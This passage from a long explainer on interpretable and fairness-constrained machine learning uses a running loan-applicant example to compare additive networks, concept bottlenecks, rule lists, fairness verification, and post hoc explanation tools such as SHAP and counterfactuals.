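If the model predicts a probability, a final function converts the sum to a value between 0 and 1. The small networks are trained together, in the same way as any other network. Each may contain thousands of weights, but it receives only one number, so a plot of its output against that number shows everything it does. Anyone can work out a score by reading one value off each plot and adding the values. Rudin's objection therefore doesn't apply to the plots (shape functions), because they are the model itself rather than an imitation of it.

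Suppose the lender trains such a model, with b = 56 and these curves:

| Input | Points added or subtracted |
|---|---|
| Income ($1,000s) | 24: −14; 30: −2; 38: +4; 45: +8; 52: +9 |
| Months overdue | 0: +9; 1: +3; 2: −1; 3: −7; 4: −11; 5: −13 |
| Postcode | North: +8; South: −8 |

Gus earns $38,000, has one overdue month and lives in South, so his score is

56 + 4 + 3 − 8 = 55.

He is five points short of a loan. His income and payment record count in his favour, and only his postcode counts against him. With a North postcode he would score 71, the same as Ben. Each curve averages zero over the ten applicants, so their average score is 56. A positive or negative number shows how an applicant compares with the average.

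A reader who knows that most people in South belong to group B can see exactly how many points they lose because of the proxy. The lender can also delete the postcode curve, which would leave Gus and Ben with 63 each.

Agarwal and colleagues suggest treating race in the same way. They trained an additive network on the Broward County records, and its curve for race showed a higher predicted risk of reoffending for Black defendants than for white or Asian ones. They would leave race in the model during training and delete its curve afterwards, which would make the model somewhat less accurate. They warn that if a designer removes race before training, its influence is likely to spread to the curves of correlated inputs, where it is harder to find. For the lender, this would mean abandoning blindness by collecting the group column and using it in training.

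Curves in real data can jump suddenly, but ordinary networks tend to smooth out the jumps. Agarwal and colleagues therefore designed a unit that multiplies its input by eʷ instead of w, so that a small change in w can make the curve much steeper. On intensive care records, the new units produced more jagged curves than standard ones but about the same accuracy, so accuracy alone doesn't show which curve a person should read.

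### What a sum rules out

In the lender's original network, Fay scores 14 points less than Ana, Gus 16 less than Ben, and Ivo 23 less than Carl. The two people in each pair differ only in postcode, so living in South lowers the score more at lower incomes and with more overdue months. The additive model subtracts 16 points from everyone who lives in South, and no setting of its curves could make it subtract more from Ivo than from Fay.

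An additive model cannot use an interaction between features, such as home language and country, as a proxy for a protected attribute. This restriction can be helpful, but many separate effects, even small ones, can still add up to a score that tracks the attribute.

A sum also can't capture effects that depend on a combination of features, which people might want the model to use, or at least want to see. Agarwal and colleagues trained a second version on the Broward County records, with separate race curves for men and women. Compared with the men's curve, the women's gave lower risk for Black defendants and higher risk for white and Hispanic ones. The first version had a single race curve for both sexes, which looked like the men's because 81% of the defendants were men. Someone reading that version could see correctly how it made decisions, but not that the pattern in the data differed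 by sex.

The additive network's typical error was about 14% larger than an unrestricted network's on California house prices, but only 5% larger on FICO's credit scores. A plausible reason is that the value of a location depends on latitude and longitude together, while an additive model has to give each longitude the same effect at every latitude.

Designers can let some combinations back in by adding terms for pairs:

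f(x) = b + Σfᵢ(xᵢ) + Σfᵢⱼ(xᵢ, xⱼ).

A person can read a pair term as a coloured map, with one input along each side. If the model paired income with postcode, living in South could count against Ivo more than against Fay. Twenty inputs make 190 possible pairs, which is more maps than anyone will study. Earlier additive models, built from decision trees, kept at most the ten most important pairs. Agarwal and colleagues used none, and they caution that more combinations may make a model harder to understand. Pairs also make the single curves harder to interpret, because the lender could move part of the income curve into the map of income and postcode, changing both pictures without changing anyone's score.

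### Monotone curves for credit

An additive model's curves can slope the wrong way. Chen and Ye trained one on the records of 30,000 credit card holders in Taiwan, 22% of whom defaulted. The model learned the misleading default rates among late payers, so its curve for the latest payment delay began to fall once the delay passed two months, and two of the curves for earlier months fell even more steeply.

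The monotone version is trained with a penalty on falling curves until none remain. This is much easier in an additive network than in an ordinary one, where the slope for one input can depend on all the others. Here each curve's slope depends only on the value of its own input, so checking closely spaced values is enough, provided the curve is smooth between them.

The constraint cost no accuracy in their tests. These are the AUCs, in per cent:

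| Model | Taiwan | Give Me Some Credit |
|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 73.6 | 77.9 |
| Unrestricted network | 78.9 | 80.0 |
| Additive network | 78.9 | 80.0 |
| Monotone additive network | 79.2 | 80.0 |

The second dataset comes from a public competition and contains about 121,000 borrowers. All the networks were tiny, with two hidden units in the unrestricted one and two per input in the others, so the comparison is weak evidence of what a large network could do. In the Taiwan data, Chen and Ye also tried leaving out sex, education, marital status and age, and found that the unrestricted network did no worse.

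The plots showed a fault that the constraint had not fixed. In the monotone model, the curve for the latest delay hardly rises after two months, so the model rates someone four months late as only slightly riskier than someone two months late. Chen and Ye call this plainly wrong. Because a flat curve is still monotone, a certificate of monotonicity would not have revealed the problem.

### A readable part and a free remainder

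Medina-Olivares, Lessmann and Crook (2026), in *FINDR*, take a different route. Their model adds a neural network to an ordinary logistic regression:

log-odds of default = b + β₁x₁ + … + βₚxₚ + d(x).

The coefficients β are as easy to read as those of any linear model, and the network d can capture curves and combinations that the linear part misses. But d could also capture linear effects, and then the coefficients would mean very little. The designers prevent this by removing from the network's internal features everything that a weighted sum of the inputs could reproduce, so that linear effects have to appear in the coefficients.

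Even with this separation, the coefficients explain the model's decisions only in part, so Medina-Olivares and colleagues measure how much they leave out. They calculate what share of the variation in log-odds comes from the linear part, and how often the linear part alone would lead to a different decision. They also change each input in turn in the direction that should raise the risk according to its coefficient, and count how often the full model's predicted risk falls instead.

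They tested the model on eight public credit datasets, with between 1,000 and 233,154 records. In six of them it was about as accurate as logistic regression, and the linear part supplied between 75% and 98% of the variation. The other two were the Taiwanese cards and Give Me Some Credit:

| | Taiwan | Give Me Some Credit |
|---|---|---|
| AUC, logistic regression | 0.722 | 0.669 |
| AUC, unrestricted network | 0.777 | 0.856 |
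| AUC, findr | 0.774 | 0.850 |
| Share of variation from the linear part | 53% | 40% |
| Decisions that differ without the network | 8.4% | 3.4% |
| Wrong direction, worst input | 47% | 22% |

The model's gains were thus largest where its coefficients were least useful as explanations. For one input in the Taiwanese data, the coefficient gave the wrong direction for nearly half of the clients, so it is almost useless for explaining an individual decision.

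The reported figures may understate how often decisions would differ, because they assume that the lender refuses anyone whose risk of default is 50% or more. In one British dataset only 4% of applicants defaulted, so hardly anyone is likely to reach that level with or without the network, and the reported disagreement is zero. A real lender would set a much lower threshold. The large gain on Give Me Some Credit may also be misleading, because logistic regression reached 0.779 on that dataset in Chen and Ye's tests, after they had dropped incomplete records and capped the number of late payments at eight. Cleaner data might therefore provide some of the gain that seems to require a flexible model, as Rudin would expect.

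Fairness enters during training, through a penalty on differences between the groups' scores. The main tests treat borrowers aged 25 or under as the protected group. The penalty lines up the scores in each group from lowest to highest and averages the gaps between scores of equal rank (the Wasserstein distance). In the lender's original network, the applicants who would repay have these scores:

A: 65, 67, 86; B: 51, 72, 74.

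The gaps are 14, 5 and 12, which average 10.3 points. Among those who would default, the scores are 21 and 61 in group A and 25 and 38 in group B, for an average gap of 13.5. The version in the main tests adds the two averages, and training then minimises

prediction error + λ · (gap among repayers + gap among defaulters).

A repair made for a single cut-off can fail when the lender changes the cut-off. This penalty acts on the whole range of scores, but it does not guarantee any particular approval rates.

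The fairness penalty reduced predictive performance much more on some datasets than on others. On the Taiwan dataset, the AUC stayed at 0.774 with λ at 0.1 but fell to 0.665 with λ at 1. On vehicle loan data it fell from 0.641 to 0.513, which is barely better than chance. The penalty can also make the coefficients less reliable. In a simulation with curved and combined effects, raising λ from 0 to 1 increased the share of wrong directions for the worst input from 4% to 42%. A lender who publishes the model's coefficients should repeat the checks after every change to the penalty.

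### Deciding from named concepts

People can understand a model's curves and coefficients only if they can understand its inputs. A single pixel of an X-ray means nothing to a doctor. Words are only slightly better, because an additive model of loan letters would give "missed" the same effect in "I missed a payment" and "I never missed a payment". Agarwal and colleagues left images and language to later work.

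A concept bottleneck first turns such raw material into something readable. Suppose the lender also receives a year of bank transactions from each applicant. Its staff go through old files and mark whether each shows a regular wage, frequent overdrafts or gambling. One network, g, learns to predict these concepts from the transactions. A second model, f, predicts repayment from the concepts alone:

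score = f(g(transactions)).

Koh, Nguyen and colleagues (2020), in *Concept Bottleneck Models*, compared three ways to train the two stages. In independent training, g learns from the human labels and f learns from the same labels, so neither is affected by the other's errors. In sequential training, g comes first and f learns from its predictions, which lets f adjust to g's mistakes. Joint training adjusts both stages at once to minimise

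error in the final prediction + λ · error in the concepts.

With a small λ, g may bend the concepts to improve the final prediction.

They tried all three on knee X-rays, with ten concepts that radiologists use to grade arthritis, and on photographs of 200 bird species, with 112 concepts such as wing colour. On the X-rays, every version was at least as accurate as an ordinary network. On the birds, the error rate was 24.0% with independent training and 19.9% with joint training, compared with 17.5% for the ordinary network. They also tested the networks on birds with changed backgrounds, so that a species photographed in forests during training might appear in a coffee shop. The error rate was 63% for the ordinary network and between 48% and 50% for the bottlenecks, presumably because many species share a wing colour, so the bottlenecks had seen each colour against many backgrounds.

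A person can also correct a concept by hand. If Gus has two part-time employers and g fails to detect his regular wage, a loan officer can change that concept to "yes" and see the new score. Koh and colleagues simulated such corrections by replacing predicted concept values with the recorded ones. Correcting two concepts per X-ray reduced the typical error from above 0.4 to about 0.3 of a grade. No radiologists took part, and the simulation assumed that every correction was right.

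How well corrections work depends on how the model was trained. When the researchers corrected all ten concepts, independent training gave the best results, because f had learned from true concepts. In a jointly trained model with λ at 0.01, corrections made the predictions slightly worse, evidently because the model's concepts no longer matched their names.

### When a concept carries more than its name

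Leakage is the usual reason for such failures. A concept score is normally a number between 0 and 1, and its exact value can carry extra information. Suppose g gives "regular wage" a score of 0.97 for applicants whose transactions come from shops in North and 0.93 for those who shop in South. Both scores count as "yes", so a test of concept accuracy would not detect the difference. But f can learn to take points off for 0.93. The model would then be using postcode, and through it group membership, in a score labelled "regular wage".

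This example is invented, but the mechanism is real. *If Concept Bottlenecks are the Question, are Foundation Models the Answer?*, a 2025 paper, illustrates it with a model that classifies people as male or female and improves its predictions by encoding the name of a basketball team in the concept "young". *Leakage and Interpretability in Concept-Based Models* (Parisini, Chakraborti and colleagues, 2025) gives a medical example, in which a model recommends cancer treatment from concepts that describe a local biopsy. The right treatment also depends on whether the cancer has spread. If no concept covers that, training favours encoding it in an existing concept, such as tumour grade. A doctor who corrects the grade then changes the recommendation for reasons unrelated to the grade.

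Parisini and colleagues measure leakage with mutual information, which is the amount that knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about another. A concept leaks if its predicted score carries more information about the final answer than its true value does:

I(predicted concept; answer) > I(true concept; answer).

They illustrate this with two yes-or-no concepts and an answer that is "yes" if either concept is. If the concepts are like independent coin tosses, the true value of the first provides 0.31 bits of information about the answer. But if the model's score for the first concept is 0.1 when both concepts are "no" and 0.4 when only the second is "yes", that score alone determines the answer and provides all 0.81 bits. Rounding the score would still give the first concept's correct value every time. A second measure does the same for what concepts reveal about each other. In their experiments,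 the two measures predicted well how a model would respond to corrections.

But a low leakage score can be misleading. *Measuring What Matters* (2026) applied both measures to four designs, training each once. For leakage about the answer, a standard bottleneck scored 0.052, a design that represents each concept by a list of numbers scored 0.098, and a probabilistic design scored 0.108. The fourth design scored only 0.002, but it predicts the answer from the image rather than the concepts, so nothing needed to leak. *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (2026) therefore also counts any route around the concepts as leakage. The measures are also new. *Measuring Leakage in Concept-Based Methods* (Makonnen, Vandenhirtz and colleagues, 2025) tested its measure mainly on synthetic data and found that the measure's stability depended on the classifier used to calculate it.

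The remedies for leakage are simple but reduce accuracy somewhat. *Latent Class Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026) lists two remedies, training the stages separately and passing on only "yes" or "no" instead of a score. Separate training does not reward g for encoding extra clues to the answer. Rounding scores to yes or no limits ten concepts to 1,024 possible descriptions of an applicant. Parisini and colleagues regard a model with both features as free of leakage by definition. According to *Uncertainty-Aware Concept Bottleneck Models with Enhanced Interpretability* (2025), independent training keeps the concepts closest to their human meaning but tends to predict less well, while sequential training is a compromise. Designs that use a list of numbers for each concept predict better, but *There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) warns that they tend to make leakage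 worse.

Even a bottleneck without leakage can discriminate. If g was trained on few applicants from South, it may fail to detect their wages more often, and the network then uses that wrong "no" in its decision. The staff who labelled the files may have made the same mistake. But an auditor can now check specifically whether the applicant has a regular wage.

### Hidden features without names

*MonoNet* (Nguyen and Rodríguez Martínez, 2019) avoids the laborious task of labelling concepts. The network's early layers can compute any features, and a few of these then pass through monotone layers to the output. Increasing any one of these few features can therefore only move the prediction in one direction, whatever the values of the others. But the designers don't choose what the features represent, so they have to work that out after training.

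In one test, the network used three hidden features to predict who earns more than $50,000 a year. The researchers sorted the training examples by each feature and compared the people at the top with those at the bottom. For the first feature, most people at the top were women who had never married, and most at the bottom were married men. A higher value of this feature lowered the predicted chance of a high income. For the other two features, the people at the top and bottom also differed in marital status, along with age, working hours, education and type of job.

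The name "unmarried woman" describes most of the people at the extremes of the first feature, which would certainly interest an auditor, but it doesn't reliably describe those in between. Monotonicity doesn't make the feature easier to interpret, because it constrains only how the prediction depends on the feature. A change to an original input can still move the hidden features, and so the prediction, in either direction. The free layers could even compute the finished prediction and pass it on as a single feature, which would satisfy the constraint without explaining how the network reached its decision.

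A later version, *MonoNet* (Nguyen, Moreno and colleagues, 2023), openly relies on post hoc explanation for the early layers. The task was to sort cells into 20 types from 13 surface markers. Three methods of interpreting one hidden feature agreed on only two markers, although two of the methods picked the same top four. Cells of the same predicted type were least clearly grouped at the interpretable layer and more clearly grouped after it, which suggests that the monotone layers contribute to the classification.

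A feature's name is easier to defend when the design gives the feature a role. Liu and colleagues trained a network to tell two handwritten digits apart through two hidden units, and constrained each unit to count for one digit and against the other. A unit that counts for the first digit can fairly be called "evidence for the first digit", though the name only identifies which digit the unit favors, not what in the image activates it.

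The monotone layers are most useful where no readable model is available, but even there they can reduce accuracy. MonoNet classified 79.5% of organ images correctly, compared with 93.5% for standard image networks. On tabular data, it did about as well as established readable models. Nguyen and colleagues accept that it may not be worth the extra effort of interpreting its features there, so a lender whose data columns already have names may have little reason to use it.

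## Imposing written rules on a learned model

When the columns in a lender's data have clear names, people can write part of the lending policy in words and impose it on the model. The lender's original network already follows the rule "approve anyone with no months overdue and an income above $40,000" for the three applicants it covers, Ana, Fay and Hana. A better test is a more generous rule that approves anyone who earns more than $35,000 and has at most one month overdue. This rule also covers Ben and Gus, and the network breaks it by refusing Gus, who scores 51 points and needs 60 for a loan.

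### Penalising violations

The lender could add a penalty to the training, as with a soft monotonicity constraint. *A Semantic Loss Function for Deep Learning with Symbolic Knowledge* (2017) provides one for any rule that people can write as a logical formula. It treats the network's outputs as probabilities and works out how likely they are to satisfy the formula:

penalty = −log P(the output satisfies the rule).

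Suppose a version of the network gives Gus a 0.4 probability of approval. Only approval satisfies the rule in his case, so the penalty is −log 0.4, or 0.92. At a probability of 0.6, it would be 0.51. The rule doesn't cover Jun, so approval and refusal both satisfy it and the penalty is zero. A formula can also link several outputs. If a network gives separate probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 for approving an application, refusing it and referring it to a person, the probability that exactly one of the three is true is 0.47, so the penalty is 0.76.

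*A Mathematical Framework and a Suite of Learning Techniques for Neural-Symbolic Systems* (2024) explains that the designer adds this penalty to the ordinary training error with a chosen weight. The penalty doesn't depend on whether an applicant repaid, so the lender can also use it for applicants it rejected in the past. But the penalty doesn't guarantee that the model will follow the rule, even for Gus. If most past borrowers like him defaulted, minimizing the sum of the error and the penalty may still leave his probability of approval below one half. *Auto-Formalizing Neuro-Symbolic Predictors* (2026) contrasts the penalty with methods that enforce a rule when the model makes a prediction. A model trained with the penalty only compares each probability with 0.5, without checking the rule again.

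### Moving the score to a permitted value

A projection layer is a final step that replaces a forbidden output with the nearest permitted one. The permitted scores run from 60 to 100 for applicants covered by the rule and from 0 to 100 for everyone else. Gus's score of 51 becomes 60, and Ana's stays at 86. *Pinet* (2025) adds such a layer to an ordinary network, so its output is always permitted, whatever its weights. The guarantee therefore covers every possible applicant who meets the rule's conditions, but not someone who is two months overdue.

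*HardNet* (2024) proves that a network with this kind of layer can still approximate any function that obeys the constraints. However, the permitted set must have a suitable shape. *Pinet* requires a convex set, which contains everything between any two of its points. The range from 60 to 100 is convex, but "below 20 or above 80" is not, and a score of 50 would be equally close to both parts. Logical rules about yes-or-no answers often create such gaps. According to *Casper* (2026), earlier methods that could handle large problems of this type approximated the logic and lost the guarantee. Casper's layer kept the guarantee in sums with more than a thousand digits.

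Projection can also make training harder. If Gus's raw score rises from 51 to 55, projection still sets his final score to 60, so the error stays the same and the computer learns nothing from the change. *Soft-Radial Projection for Constrained End-to-End Learning* (2026) says the quality of this learning signal has not been studied enough and proposes a different kind of layer.

### Letting the rule decide

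An override leaves the network unchanged but uses written rules to make some of the decisions. In *Hybrid Predictive Model* (2019), the system first checks whether a case meets any rule for a positive answer, then whether it meets any rule for a negative one. The black box decides only the cases that meet no rule. Gus gets his loan because he meets the approval rule, and the lender can state that reason exactly. The guarantee covers the same people as the projection layer's, but an override also works with a model that the lender bought and cannot retrain.

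If the lender also refuses everyone with five or more months overdue, the rules decide six of the ten cases, and the network decides only those of Carl, Dora, Ivo and Jun. The rules in this research come from data rather than a policy department, and *Gaining Free or Low-Cost Transparency with Interpretable Partial Substitute* (2018) found that they could make some of a black box's decisions with little or no loss of accuracy.

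An override can also enforce a limit on group outcomes. *Fairness Shields* (2024) describes a program that checks decisions one by one and changes as few as possible to keep the measured bias below a threshold. The lender's approval rates are 80% and 40%, so with a limit of 25 percentage points after ten applicants, the program would have to change at least one decision. Approving one more person in group B would be enough, but Hardt and colleagues' objection to statistical parity applies here too, because that person could be Jun instead of Gus. The program also has to base its changes on each applicant's group, which looks a lot like disparate treatment.

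### Replacing the network with a rule list

The lender could discard the network and use the rule alone, approving anyone who earns more than $35,000 and has at most one month overdue, and refusing everyone else. This is a rule list with one rule and a default. It gets nine of the ten applicants right, compared with the network's eight, and its only mistake is refusing Dora. Since the rule list is the whole model, anyone can tell what it will do for any possible applicant.

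A computer can also learn such lists from data. Angelino, Larus-Stone and colleagues (2017), in *Learning Certifiably Optimal Rule Lists for Categorical Data*, presented an algorithm called CORELS, which minimises

share of wrong predictions + λ · number of rules.

With λ at 0.15, the lender's list has a total penalty of 0.1 + 0.15 = 0.25. If the rule "approve anyone with exactly four months overdue" were added, the list would classify Dora correctly too, but its penalty would rise to 0.30, so the algorithm would choose the shorter list.

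CORELS can find the best rule list without trying every one. The first rule that applies decides a case, so later rules cannot correct an earlier rule's mistakes. Any longer list with the same beginning therefore has a penalty of at least the mistakes so far plus λ for each rule so far. If this minimum is already higher than the penalty of the best list found, the algorithm discards all those longer lists at once. When no lists remain to check, it has proved that no list built from the candidate conditions has a lower penalty on the training data. This doesn't guarantee that the list is accurate on new cases or fair.

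Rudin's example of three rules that match COMPAS comes from this work. Angelino and colleagues used the records of 6,907 defendants in Broward County to predict who would face a new charge within two years. This is a typical list:

1. If the defendant is 18–20 and male, predict yes.
2. Otherwise, if the defendant is 21–22 with two or three prior offences, predict yes.
3. Otherwise, if the defendant has more than three prior offences, predict yes.
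4. Otherwise, predict no.

The researchers trained on nine tenths of the records, tested on the rest, and repeated this ten times. On average, the lists were right 66.5% of the time and COMPAS was right 66.0% of the time, counting a medium or high score as a yes. None of eight other algorithms did better by a statistically significant margin. None of these results is impressive, because always predicting "no" would have been right for 54% of the defendants.

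Angelino and colleagues also let the algorithm use conditions about race, but none of the best lists included them. Even so, both the lists and COMPAS wrongly predicted a new charge more often for Black defendants than for white ones. The likely reason was easy to find because the lists are so short. Black defendants in the data tended to be younger and had 4.4 past crimes on average, compared with 2.6 for white defendants. Angelino and colleagues don't claim that their lists are fair. They also found that a list using only age and prior offences, and not sex, was about as accurate.

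Aïvodji, Ferry and colleagues (2019), in *Learning Fair Rule Lists*, added a fairness limit. Their algorithm, FairCORELS, accepts a list as the best so far only if it stays within the limit. One of their measures, equalized odds, adds the gap between groups in correct "yes" predictions among reoffenders to the gap in false ones among everyone else. These are two of their lists for the Broward County data:

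| | No fairness limit | Limit on equalized odds |
|---|---|---|
| Rule 1 | more than 3 priors: yes | no juvenile misdemeanours, 1 prior: no |
| Rule 2 | male, 21–22: yes | no juvenile crimes, aged 26–45: no |
| Rule 3 | 18–20: yes | no juvenile crimes, no priors: no |
| Rule 4 | 23–25, 2–3 priors: yes | – |
| Everyone else | no | yes |
| Accuracy | 68.1% | 59.1% |
| Gap between races | 0.217 | 0.048 |

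The fairer list is much less accurate, and its rules help to explain why. It predicts that a 30-year-old with ten prior offences and no juvenile record won't reoffend, but that a 50-year-old with two prior offences will. On census data about income, a limit on statistical parity reduced accuracy much less, from 82.9% to 80.1%, and narrowed the gap between men and women from 0.091 to 0.019. The algorithm stops when its search tree becomes too large, so it may miss better lists.

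Later work made the choice of list less arbitrary. *Computing the Collection of Good Models for Rule Lists* (2022) extends CORELS to find every nearly optimal list. Together these lists form Rudin's Rashomon set, which a court could search for a list that doesn't use sex. The survey *Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization* (2026) cites similar work on whole sets of decision trees, as well as work on solvers that repair unfair trees.

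### Verifying that a protected attribute has no direct effect

One rule comes close to the ban on disparate treatment: changing only the protected attribute must not change the decision. If s is the attribute, x is everything else about the applicant and f is the decision, the rule requires

f(x, s) = f(x, s′) for every x, s and s′.

The lender's network satisfies this automatically, because it never receives the group. The rule needs checking only when the attribute is among the inputs.

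*Fairify* (Biswas and Rajan, 2022) checks it with an automated solver. The solver is given two copies of the network, with the same x but different s, and searches for an applicant whom one copy approves and the other refuses. It may find one, prove that none exists or run out of time. As with certifying monotonicity, each additional hidden unit can double the number of cases, so Fairify divides the possible applicants into small regions. Many units are never active within a region, and the program can remove them before the solver starts.

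*FairQuant* (Kim, Wang and Wang, 2024) saves time by calculating ranges instead of exact outputs. In the paper's small example, a network takes an applicant's interview score (1 to 5), sex and years of experience (0 to 5), and hires anyone whose output is above zero. For interview scores of 4 and 5, the output is between 1.49 and 2.65 for women and between 1.0 and 2.36 for men. Both ranges are above zero, so the network hires everyone in this region, regardless of sex. This check covers 12 of the 30 possible combinations of interview score and experience. Where a range includes zero, the program splits the region and tries again. It finds a fairness violation among the lowest interview scores, where the network would hire a woman with a score of 1 and three years of experience but not a man with the same score and experience.

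Kim and colleagues tested 32 networks and found violations in all of them. They also calculated the share of possible inputs for which the protected attribute provably makes no difference. Here are four of the networks:

| Data | Inputs | Hidden units | Proved | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recidivism | 6 | 10,000 | 97.6% | 101 s |
| Bank marketing | 16 | 300 | 87.0% | 71 s |
| German credit | 20 | 50 | 32.7% | 10 s |
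| Income | 13 | 128 | 19.1% | 4 min |

The result for the network with 10,000 hidden units is less impressive than the network's size suggests, because the reported counts and percentages imply that its other five inputs have only about 624 possible combinations, few enough to test one by one. The German credit data allow hundreds of trillions of possible applicants, and the program left most of them undecided even for a network with 50 units. The percentages also count possible applicants, however unlikely, rather than real ones.

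Progress since then has been modest. Zhao, Toda and Kitamura (2025), in *Quantitative Verification of Fairness in Tree Ensembles*, extended the general approach behind FairQuant to other kinds of model and found that it scaled poorly. *NNV3* (2026) took less than a second per person and verified 87% to 89% of the people it checked, but the two networks it checked had only 24 and 50 hidden units. Fukuda, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Branch and Bound for Relational Verification of Neural Networks*, still describe comparing two runs of a network as much underexplored. Approximate methods like theirs can also raise false alarms, although running the network on the suspected pair shows whether an alarm is false.

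What should a lender do with a network that fails? The simplest remedy is to enter the same value of s for everyone, which makes the rule true without a solver. Most researchers try to repair or retrain the network instead:

- Ma, Xuan and colleagues (2026), in *Provable Fairness Repair for Deep Neural Networks*, use a solver to adjust the last layer. Their proof covers chosen applicants and everyone similar to them. Across all possible inputs, they measured an average improvement of 93%, without a guarantee.
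- Akash, Kumar and colleagues (2025), in *Uncovering Discrimination Clusters*, learn rules that describe where violations occur and use them as guardrails. On one network, this reduced the violations they found from 2,245 to about 770.
- Zhang and Sun (2025), in *Correct-By-Construction*, start from a network that provably satisfies the rule and train it in a way that preserves the property.

Biswas and Rajan also propose a stricter rule, under which two people from different groups should get the same decision even if they differ slightly in other ways, such as by five years of age. This may be reasonable when comparing a particular applicant with similar people, but it cannot hold for everyone. A chain of small differences in income and overdue months connects any approved applicant to any refused one in the same postcode, so the lender would have to give them all the same decision. Even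 a network that satisfies the basic rule can still use postcode as a proxy for group.

### Conflicts, unclear terms and missing facts

Written rules can contradict each other. Suppose the lender also decides to refuse anyone who earns less than $40,000 and has any months overdue. Ben and Gus now meet the conditions for both approval and refusal. Equal penalties for the two rules add up to −log p − log(1 − p), which is lowest at p = ½, so training would push both applicants' scores towards that value. A projection layer would have no permitted score to give them. An override would approve them if it checked the approval rules first, and people might not notice the contradiction. Defenders of written rules can answer that conflicts are easy to find, because a solver can look for an applicant who meets both sets of conditions. Old loan files may contain equally contradictory policies, and a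 network trained on them would learn those policies without giving anyone a text to check.

Rules also need inputs with clear meanings, which is a problem when a network has to learn the inputs itself, as in a concept bottleneck. If the network learns "regular wage" and "few overdrafts" only from the rule that applicants with both should get a loan, it could swap the two concepts and still satisfy the rule. *Constraint-Based Analysis of Reasoning Shortcuts in Neurosymbolic Learning* (2026) studies when a set of rules leaves only one possible meaning for each concept. The rule in this example does not, so the lender would need some files with human labels. For ordinary data columns, Angelino and colleagues argue that unclear inputs are a bigger problem for COMPAS, which relies on many answers that are hard to verify, than for their rule lists, which need only age, sex and a count of past offences.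 They admit that simple inputs don't prevent mistakes, since courts have miscalculated even a fully transparent score with nine factors.

A short list can also leave out the fact that matters most to a particular person. Dora would repay, but the lender's rule rejects her because of her income and overdue months, and nothing else in her file can help her. Angelino and colleagues can reply that COMPAS's additional questions did not make it more accurate in Broward County. That is a good argument about averages, but two equally accurate models can be wrong about different people, and the original network approved Dora. A lender could use the rule only for approvals and send everyone else to the network or a loan officer. Dora would then get another chance, though the reasons for the decision would no longer fit in one sentence.

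## The case for leaving the model free and explaining it afterwards

A monotonicity constraint would have stopped the lender's original network from scoring Dora above Carl. But Dora would repay and Carl would not, so the network ranked them correctly. Perhaps four late payments on a modest income in North are typical of people who went through a bad patch and recovered. Defenders of unrestricted models don't need to know whether that is the reason. They argue that data contain useful patterns that nobody would think to permit in advance. An unrestricted network can use any combination of inputs, while the designer of an additive model has to choose which ones to allow, and twenty inputs make 1,140 groups of three alone.

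Explaining the network after training also has practical advantages. The two best-known tools, SHAP and LIME, only need to query a model, so they work on any kind, including one that the lender bought and cannot inspect. A lender can also keep the same tools when it replaces its model. Both are widely used in finance, according to *Accurate Ensembles, Fragile Narratives* (2026).

Different people also need different explanations. An applicant wants to know why the lender refused and what to do about it. Compliance staff want to know which inputs cause a gap between groups, and risk managers want to know how the model will behave when the economy changes. Working with FinRegLab, a nonprofit research centre, Blattner and Spiess (2023) tested explanation tools on all three tasks in *Machine Learning Explainability & Fairness*. No tool did best at everything, so they advise lenders to choose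 tools by purpose.

### Dividing the credit among inputs

SHAP is based on the Shapley value, which comes from game theory and divides what a group produces among its members. Here the members are a model's inputs, and the product is the difference between two applicants' scores. Gus scores 51 and Ana scores 86. To explain the gap of 35 points, start with Ana's file and replace her details with his, one at a time. The effect of each replacement can depend on the order, so the Shapley value is the average over all orders. If income and overdue months count as a single input called "finances", there are only two orders, and the table of applicants already contains all the scores:

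| Order | Effect of finances | Effect of postcode |
|---|---|---|
| Finances first | 86 → 67: −19 | 67 → 51: −16 |
| Postcode first | 72 → 51: −21 | 86 → 72: −14 |
| Average | −20 | −15 |

For n inputs, let v(S) be the score when the inputs in a set S have Gus's values and the rest have Ana's. The share of input i is

φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] · [ v(S with i) − v(S) ],

summing over every set S that leaves out i. The first bracket is the proportion of orders in which exactly the inputs in S come before i. The shares always add up to the whole gap. With twenty inputs, each share depends on more than half a million such sets, so SHAP usually estimates the shares, and it averages over many comparison applicants instead of using only Ana.

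The explanation for Gus's low score depends on whom he is compared with. When he is compared with Ana, the main reason is his finances. When he is compared with Ben, whose finances are identical, postcode accounts for the whole 16-point difference. Both explanations are correct, but only the second would alarm an auditor.

Shapley values can also hide how inputs combine. Suppose another network adds 20 points for applicants who have both a regular wage and savings, and nothing for those with only one of the two. For an applicant with both, compared with one who has neither, whichever input comes first adds 0 and the other adds 20. Each share is therefore

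½ · 0 + ½ · 20 = 10.

Splitting the credit equally is reasonable, since neither input has any effect alone. But a model that adds 10 points for a wage and 10 for savings would produce the same explanation. If the applicant lost her job, the first model would take away 20 points and the second only 10.

LIME makes many slightly altered copies of an applicant, scores them with the original model, and fits a simple linear model to the results. Its explanation is a short list of weights that apply only to similar applicants. The copies are random, and *Accurate Ensembles, Fragile Narratives* notes that the explanation can change from one run to the next.

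### Saying what would have changed the decision

A counterfactual explanation describes a change to the applicant, preferably a small one, that would have reversed the decision. With a North postcode, Gus would have scored 67 and got his loan. With Fay's income of $52,000 and no overdue months, he would have got it despite his South postcode. Both statements describe what the model itself does, so Rudin's objection to imitations of a black box doesn't apply. But each is incomplete, and a lender could tell Gus about the income and leave out the postcode.

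Turning counterfactuals into advice is harder. Blattner and Spiess asked technology companies to find a realistic path to approval within a year for each of 3,000 rejected applicants. A credit history can get longer in that time but not shorter, and a person's income probably won't double. Some companies picked the inputs with the largest Shapley values and tried changing them until the model approved the applicant. One company looked for a group of approved applicants that the rejected applicant could most easily come to resemble, and others used search algorithms. For complex models, a few plausible changes were often not enough to get an applicant approved, because each of several hundred inputs had only a small effect.

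Advice that would change the model's decision may still fail in practice. Someone told to pay down credit cards may take out a personal loan to do it, which can cancel much of the benefit. Blattner and Spiess point out that predicting this requires knowledge of cause and effect that the data alone cannot provide.

### Copying the model and comparing the copy with the facts

An auditor who cannot query a model may still have a file of its past scores. *Distill-and-Compare* (Tan, Caruana and colleagues, 2017) used such files to train two additive models, one to reproduce the black box's scores, which researchers call distillation, and the other to predict what happened to the same people. Because both models are sums of curves, the auditor can subtract one set of curves from the other. If the copy of the lender's network took 16 points off for living in South and the model of actual repayment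 took off 6, the network would be penalising people in South by 10 points more than the repayment records justify.

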